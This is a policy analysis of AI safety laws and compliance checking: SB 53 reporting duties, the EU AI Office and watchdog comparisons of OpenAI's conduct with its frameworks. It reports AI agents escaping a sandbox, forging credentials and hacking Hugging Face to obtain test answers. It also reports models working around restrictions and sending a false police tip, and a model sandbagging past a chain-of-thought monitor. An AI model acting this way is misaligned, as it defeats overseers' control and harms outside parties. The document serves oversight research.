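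SB 53 already requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use. OpenAI's amendment would go further, because the state would choose a safety measure and a company couldn't avoid the duty by writing a vague framework. The proposal is narrow, though. OpenAI has in mind incidents in which a model could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would not obviously cover a model that only disabled its own developer's monitoring.

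Some people suspected OpenAI of trying to burden its competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI, said the new duties would raise costs for independent developers and "smaller upstarts", and could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He also thinks the protections may be necessary, and sees no contradiction between the two views. OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, it had itself warned that early-stage teams often can't absorb costs that large firms can.

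The seriousness of the problem depends on which companies the amendment covers. A developer with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue currently has to publish only basic facts about the model, and is not subject to SB 53's fines. Most small rivals would pay nothing if lawmakers placed the monitoring duty only on large developers, but Kimura's concern would be a strong one if the duty covered every frontier developer.

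Exempting small companies also has a drawback. A start-up with rich investors can train a powerful model before it has many customers, and that model could break into another company's computers just as easily as OpenAI's did. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue, like the one Anthropic proposed in 2025, would cover such a start-up while still exempting companies that are actually small.

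### The federal position

OpenAI presents its work with the states as a route to national rules. *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (Kim, 2026) describes OpenAI's idea of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt the core safety standards first and a federal standard then builds on them. Kim also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a large sum to a political group that wants a single federal regime instead of separate state laws. The two positions are compatible if the federal standard is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces.

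Congress has not passed a law like SB 53. The Springfield Business Journal reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many of them were "captive to special interests".

President Trump, who has opposed AI rules that differ from state to state, signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month. In another order, the federal government asks companies to show it powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

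The Trump administration relies mainly on voluntary safety commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord's four steps include setting up "robust internal controls", having an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and forming a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

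Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious at the same event, saying that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

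The accord goes further than SB 53 by calling for audits, a requirement California dropped from its bill before passing it. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe obliges the company to publish those reports. A company that ignored the accord would face no fine under it, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because the evidence would be inside the company.

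The accord leaves the state laws in force. SB 53 gives way where federal law preempts it, but the accord is a voluntary agreement, not a federal law. The signatories allowed for a later federal law, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Its effect on the state laws would depend on how Congress worded the preemption clause. The duty to publish a framework and follow it would survive a clause limited to incident reporting, but a clause covering all state rules on catastrophic AI risk would end that duty unless Congress enacted an equivalent.

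California and New York may let a developer meet state incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also require independent audits equivalent to the act's.

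## Reports that go to regulators and not to the public

California keeps some of the evidence it collects under SB 53 confidential. Large developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports, but they send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. Cal OES also receives incident reports. A confidential filing can include details that would help attackers or competitors if published, but it is of little use unless officials read it and can act on it.

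### Summaries of internal risk

According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers file these summaries through a secure online portal. They are due every three months, unless the developer chooses "another reasonable schedule" and tells the office in writing. The office has no stated power to reject that schedule, so a company could probably report once a year until the attorney general persuaded a court that a year was too long.

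Each filing summarizes "any assessment" the company has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. An official could compare the filing with the company's framework and notice, for example, that the company promised an assessment before each major internal deployment but reported none. The official would have only the summary, though, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, interview staff or test the model.

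It is also unclear what happens after a summary arrives. The law, in AGORA's archived copy, requires the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and exempts the summaries from public records requests. The office must review the incident reports that developers send, but the law contains no similar duty for the summaries. The clause that lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government doesn't mention the summaries, and the state's annual report leaves them out, so a developer could send an accurate and alarming summary that nobody acted on.

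The summaries may still deter some dishonesty, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements and its fines apply to them too. If an internal model later caused harm, the attorney general could check what the company had told the state beforehand. The office is also gaining some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report with Singer and others, now works there.

### Incident reports in California and Illinois

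Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police instead of Cal OES.

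A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. This is a weakness, because early accounts of an incident are often incomplete. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company attacked by an AI agent could presumably file one. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Under the law, officials "may" share incident reports with legislators and the governor, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that the office would share the reports, possibly after redacting trade secrets, but the law does not require it to. Legislators might therefore see nothing before the office's annual report.

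The office must produce that report every year from 1 January 2027, using anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which company was involved if the report describes an incident in any detail, but they would learn little about the cause from totals alone. The report could show whether serious incidents are becoming more common, but it isn't designed to show whether a particular developer followed its framework.

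Illinois will require faster reports when its law takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate GOP. They will report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a 72-hour deadline, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

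Sending reports directly to the attorney general is probably as important as the shorter deadline. In California, reports go first to an agency that can't sue, and the attorney general may not see them unless that agency passes them on. Developers often won't yet know what happened by the 72-hour deadline, but that would matter less if they had to file a fuller report later.

### The Hugging Face break-in

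In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and had meant to keep them off the internet. The models, running as many separate agents, left the test environment and searched other companies' computers for the answers to their test. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers and broke into it. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

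Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They still ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

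OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates in this table. Forlini's timeline shows when the attack started and ended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reach the internet and exchange messages without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents disrupt an internal service |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents attack outside systems, mainly Hugging Face's |
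| 13 to 19 July | Agents turn back to OpenAI's own research network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

Hugging Face found the break-in first. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and contained the intrusion itself and had informed law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That appears to be true, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had told the public.

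One OpenAI team had seen some of the agents' behavior in late May, six weeks before the attack, but this evidence didn't reach the people who needed it. The leaders who dealt with the disruption in July didn't know how significant it was. They fixed several flaws and restarted the tests.

It is hard to say when a company has "discovered" an incident like this one. If discovery means understanding that a model has broken into another company, OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July and told the public the next day, well within California's 15-day deadline and Illinois's 72-hour deadline. If any employee seeing a model escape its controls counts as discovery, OpenAI was weeks late in telling anyone. The second definition would be too strict for most minor escapes, but the first gives companies little reason to make sure that warnings reach the right people.

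### Did OpenAI have to report it?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. It said California's law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials reached the same conclusion, saying the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

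SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and KQED's description leaves one of them out.

| What the law covers | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because there were no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Almost certainly not, because the harm was far too small |
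| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because there were no reported injuries |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The agents escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both. But a catastrophe also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Property can be intangible, so the data the agents took might count, but there is no sign of losses near that size. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

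The deception category is different because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, and forged administrator credentials for an internal system. The state could argue that forging credentials is a deceptive technique. OpenAI could reply that deception means making a person believe something false, and that its agents broke through technical barriers without trying to fool anyone. It has described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. SB 53 doesn't define deception, so a court would have to choose between these readings.

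KQED's point about evaluations is weaker. The exclusion applies only to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether models could exploit flaws in software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI and escape. The agents had also begun getting around OpenAI's controls during training in May and June, when there was no evaluation to exclude.

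The state would still have to show that the conduct demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which would help the state's case. But being able to break into a technology company doesn't necessarily mean being able to cause a billion dollars in damage. Whether the models had reached OpenAI's own Critical threshold is a separate question.

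KQED was therefore probably right that three of the categories didn't apply, but it was too confident about the law as a whole. OpenAI had a reasonable argument that it didn't need to report the incident, but it wasn't clearly exempt. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the State Assembly's privacy committee, also considers it unclear whether the law required companies to report any of the past year's incidents. In December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would require reports of loss-of-control incidents and lower the threshold for a catastrophe from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one.

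If OpenAI had filed a report anyway, the report would have been exempt from public records requests. The public learned what happened because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish their own accounts.

### When the victim doesn't notice

Hugging Face had a security team and its own AI tools to detect intruders, which many victims will not have. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and everyday use inside the company. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

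In July, one of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The tip was labeled as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the episode, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

A false tip is much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but the delay was longer. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after the attack on its systems ended, without help from OpenAI. The police had no obvious way to know that an AI model had written the tip, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them.

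SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report of the tip. No one was injured, and filing a false police report isn't one of the crimes in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Haiku is also the smallest of Anthropic's current models, and may have been trained with less computing power than the law's threshold. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with models below that threshold.

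A shorter deadline might not have helped the police either. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed in August would help, because a company that has to look for incidents will usually discover them sooner. But the proposal focuses on security breaches, so it would probably not cover a model that fills in a public form with false information.

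Voluntary disclosure also leaves gaps. In September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. The incident had not been public before, and SB 53 didn't cover it, as Mission Local reported. OpenAI now has a public page for such cases, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, with updates for July, August and September. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in there as the most severe activity of its kind it has identified so far, but outsiders can't tell how many cases the company has missed.

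### Employees as a source

An employee may know that a large developer skipped a test promised in its framework, which would violate SB 53 even if there was no incident to report. The law protects some employees who report violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. It also protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but not proof.

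Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The company has to send whoever raises a concern monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

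These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments that narrowed them in this way. An engineer who saw a falsified test result while working on another product might not be covered. Contractors aren't covered because the law's text refers only to employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law includes them.

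Employees outside safety roles still have some protection. An older California whistleblower law covers employees in general, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations under it. An engineer could use that law to report a broken promise in the developer's framework. An employee's role matters more when the employee sees a serious danger that violates no rule, because SB 53's specific protection for reporting such dangers covers only safety staff.

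These reports can provide better evidence about compliance than anything else California receives in confidence, because they can come from people who saw what the company did. But the public won't see them, because they are exempt from records requests and the attorney general will publish only anonymized totals and summaries, starting in 2027. SB 53 also doesn't specifically protect employees who go to a journalist.

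### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's regulator receives more information than California's and has stronger powers to request what it hasn't been given. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. Developers can show that they are complying by signing a voluntary code of practice.

A signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. Before putting a covered model on the European market, it also sends a model report describing the model's risks, the company's tests and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Office gets the full documents, while the public gets summaries only to the extent that they help others assess or reduce the risks. An official can therefore compare the framework with the model report to check whether the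 company took each step it promised, and has far more detail to work from than a reader of the public versions.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some kinds of harm to people or property. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than anything in SB 53 does. It is less clear how the code would treat OpenAI's research model, which the company used only internally, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the break-in, was a commercial product.

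Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. This was 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The Commission has three main powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the developer.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, for example when the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying.
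- Under Article 93, it can request corrective measures. These can include further safeguards or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model.

The power to demand documents is probably the most useful one for checking whether a company followed its framework. If a company promised to test a model before its first internal use, the Office could ask for the dated test records. The Office's own evaluation might show that the model was dangerous, but it usually wouldn't show whether the company had followed its procedure.

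There appears to be no public record of the Office using any of these powers. Martino Lena describes them in her article of 2 November 2026 but gives no example of their use. The Office could still have requested documents without announcing it.

Officials who can demand documents still need to know which ones to ask for, and Martino Lena's criticism of the code, that developers largely decide what is relevant, applies here too. The code requires developers to justify some choices, such as their criteria for accepting a risk, but they have a lot of freedom in how fully they do so.

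She gives the example of Anthropic, which did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but they were at the company's discretion. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, which would let officials see some of the evidence before the companies select and summarize it.

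### Securities filings

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed companies, so they must describe their material risks in annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A private developer does not have this duty merely because it builds advanced AI, but a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic must file a registration statement describing its main risks before it can offer shares to the public on an American exchange. These filings exist to protect investors and, unlike most others in this section, are public.

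A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares. If a company misleads investors about such a fact, the commission can take action, and people who lost money on the shares may be able to sue. A hospital that suffered a cyberattack because of the same false statement generally couldn't sue under these rules unless it had also traded the shares.

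Materiality to investors is therefore a poor guide to public safety. A danger that falls mostly on other people may cost the developer very little. The false police tip, for example, would hardly have affected Anthropic's finances. A copyright lawsuit might be very important to investors but reveal no physical danger. The test in SB 53 is almost the opposite, since losses in share value don't count toward whether an event is catastrophic.

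Companies can also describe risk in very general terms, such as by warning in an annual report that AI models "could behave unexpectedly" without saying which models did so or which safeguards failed. This may be enough for an investor who only wants to know that the risk exists, but it doesn't help someone checking a framework. The filings are more useful when they contradict the company's other documents. If a developer told investors that it couldn't reliably control its agents, but said in a public system card that its controls were sufficient, a regulator would have good reason to ask for the evidence behind both statements.

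## Comparing a company's conduct with its own framework

Anyone can compare what a developer promised with what it later published, without access to confidential filings. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, records changes to their safety policies and apparent violations on a dashboard called Watchtower. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, challenged OpenAI three times in 2026 over whether the company was following its own frameworks.

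### How a watchdog makes the comparison

A checker first quotes the exact duty, including what triggers it and any exceptions. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers several safeguards. As an exception, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but it must announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. A checker who finds a safeguard missing has to look for such an announcement before alleging a breach.

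The checker next looks in the system card for the trigger and then for the safeguard. OpenAI promises to describe its safeguards for any model above the High threshold, though it may redact or summarize them. If a required safeguard is missing from the card for such a model, either the safeguard didn't exist or OpenAI failed to describe it as promised. The checker then asks the company to explain and compares its answer with the framework's wording.

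In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how the Midas Project compared Google's conduct with its framework. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations.

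A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model. The guess is reasonable, but the complaint doesn't depend on it, because a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. Google's second answer was the better defense. Its framework promised evaluations, and Google said it had done them, although outsiders couldn't see the results.

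Precise promises are easier to check. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A checker can test that claim by checking whether the framework exempts coding models. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

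### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, covers the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that this coding model had reached the High level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

A High cyber rating under the framework requires OpenAI to secure the model, guard against misuse before releasing it, and have safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, so these safeguards can include monitoring that stops harmful actions and limits on what the model can access.

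The Midas Project found the High rating in the card but not the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the card that this monitoring didn't prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report is an internal OpenAI document describing its protections and how well they work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had broken its framework and thereby SB 53.

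OpenAI had already responded in the card, saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Under the framework, a model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

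The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column explaining the risk, not in its column of required safeguards. OpenAI explains there that an autonomous model able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring could stop the company from tracking every other risk. The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy. On the most natural reading, OpenAI was explaining why it wanted the safeguards, and they were due as soon as it treated a model as High.

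Both sides can cite another passage. In a separate table of abilities that OpenAI is still studying, the response listed for long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report for models with "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". OpenAI can argue that this applies only to autonomous models, because it appears in the row on autonomy. Read literally, it covers every High model, including the earlier ones that OpenAI had treated as High in biology. The column is headed "Potential response", so it is unclear whether OpenAI was promising anything.

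At least one outside reader had noticed the uncertainty before it mattered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 LessWrong post, listed misalignment safeguards among the duties for a High cyber model, followed by the word "probably". This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the framework was ambiguous, although the reader still thought the Midas Project's later interpretation was more likely.

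Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed grounds for thinking that Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this. The card's other evidence is mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. But OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its own simulated networks, where the model completed 80% of the scenarios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

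OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

The Midas Project therefore had the better argument, though a court might accept that the wording was unclear. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Johnston told Nolan that the apparent violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when needed. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

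Public documents make it easier to show that a safeguard is missing than that it is too weak. The Codex card also reports weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking its main cyber filter and found six jailbreaks that worked on all six forbidden requests in the test. The UK AI Security Institute built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because it expected to detect users who got past the filter. Outsiders may doubt that judgment, but they would struggle to prove a breach because the framework lets OpenAI decide whether its safeguards are sufficient.

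### Whether the July models were Critical

Five months later, two OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted critics who thought the models had reached the Critical level. If they had, OpenAI was supposed to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards.

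The framework defines a Critical cyber model in two ways, and the first requires exploits "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the July models qualified on "a plain reading", because they had worked alone for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the flaws may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

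The critics have a better case under the other definition, which covers a model that can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets given only a general goal. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. They also used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and OpenAI's framework lists attacks with new zero-day exploits as an example of novel operations. It is less clear whether Hugging Face counted as a "hardened" target. Peter Wildeford, now at the AI Policy Network, said that if the break-in didn't qualify, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

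OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating and promised a technical report instead. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed Sol as High rather than Critical, but didn't say whether it had reconsidered that rating after the break-in. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it had never officially rated the unreleased model Critical. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model.

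Once OpenAI had deactivated the model, it no longer needed to halt the model's development, but it was still unclear whether the company had followed its framework before then. The framework covers agents used only inside the company if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". A model more capable than Sol may well have met that description, in which case OpenAI should have assessed it. OpenAI gave no rating for the model in either announcement.

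OpenAI applied its Critical rules to Astra, which had no part in the break-in. In its August and September accounts, it explained that it also stopped other work that summer, including some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | How long | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | From just after the break-in until each kind of work met new controls | The break-in |
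| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some Astra training | Two weeks | Making its research environments more secure after the break-in |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Setting higher safety and security requirements |
| Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls | From 7 August until the work met the controls | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical |

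Only the pause in Astra work clearly followed from the framework's threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown, though the framework's word is "halt" and OpenAI continued some smaller-scale training. The company attributed the wider slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

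The break-in also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had excused the missing misalignment safeguards by saying Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked alone for days. "So where are the safeguards now?" Johnston asked. In August, OpenAI acknowledged its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. In September, it said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

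OpenAI could reply that testing a model isn't "large-scale internal deployment", the only internal use the High cyber rule mentions. That may be a correct reading of the framework, but it would mean OpenAI had stronger protections around its customers' use of the models than around its own tests of how well they could hack.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Under the system it described in August, staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This is much closer to what the Midas Project said was missing in February.

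### The missing risk tiers

Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July. Both descriptions may have been right at the time, because on 28 May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California law.

It is less certain which document had that role between January, when SB 53 took effect, and May. It was most likely the Preparedness Framework. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53, the company defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and, in the replies that Nolan reported, didn't object that this was the wrong document. But OpenAI doesn't name the earlier legal framework in the new one or in the accompanying announcement. This matters because breaking the Preparedness Framework in February could have led to a fine under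 the duty to comply, while breaking it in June might not have.

In September, the Midas Project checked OpenAI's conduct against the new document. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, with different safeguards for each tier. They wrote that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

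In its framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It says it tailors safeguards to a model's abilities, but it doesn't list safeguards for each tier. It promises to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", which doesn't clearly include the tier itself.

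A reader can work out some of the missing tiers because OpenAI copied several definitions almost word for word from the Preparedness Framework.

| Category | Tiers in the new framework | Closest Preparedness Framework levels | Published rating for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | High matches Tier 2, and Critical matches Tier 3 | Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High matches Tier 2, and Critical matches Tier 3 (for biology and chemistry) | High, as a precaution |
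| Harmful manipulation | None defined yet | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | None, apart from an overlap with AI self-improvement | None |

The missing tier label matters little for cyber offense, since a Critical model is plainly in Tier 3, but it matters more for loss of control. In that category, a Tier 2 model has about the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being caught, a monitor of this kind missed most of the model's deliberate wrong answers. One test doesn't prove that Astra belongs in Tier 2, but it is a good reason to ask which tier OpenAI thinks the model is in.

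OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also repeated its May explanation of how the two frameworks fit together. In these statements, OpenAI did not say whether it had assigned the tiers.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. It records the results of its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, and signatories to the European code send their full model reports to the AI Office. But OpenAI also says this report is its transparency report under California law, and such reports must be public and must summarize the results of catastrophic risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to publish a summary of the results, whether or not it used the word "tier". The company could argue that the alignment section of the system card was that summary,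 since the law sets no minimum level of detail.

The complaint is therefore fairly weak on labels but stronger on the lack of a stated conclusion about loss of control. OpenAI does not appear to have corrected the Astra card to add the tiers. Its correction eight days after the article concerned only the medical test.

A company can also pass this kind of check because its framework requires little. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, because the document defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The more detailed commitments are in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

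### When a company holds a model back

A framework is supposed to make a company stop when a model is too dangerous, so a delayed release may be evidence that the framework is working. The release may also have been delayed for another reason, such as the company's leaders changing their minds.

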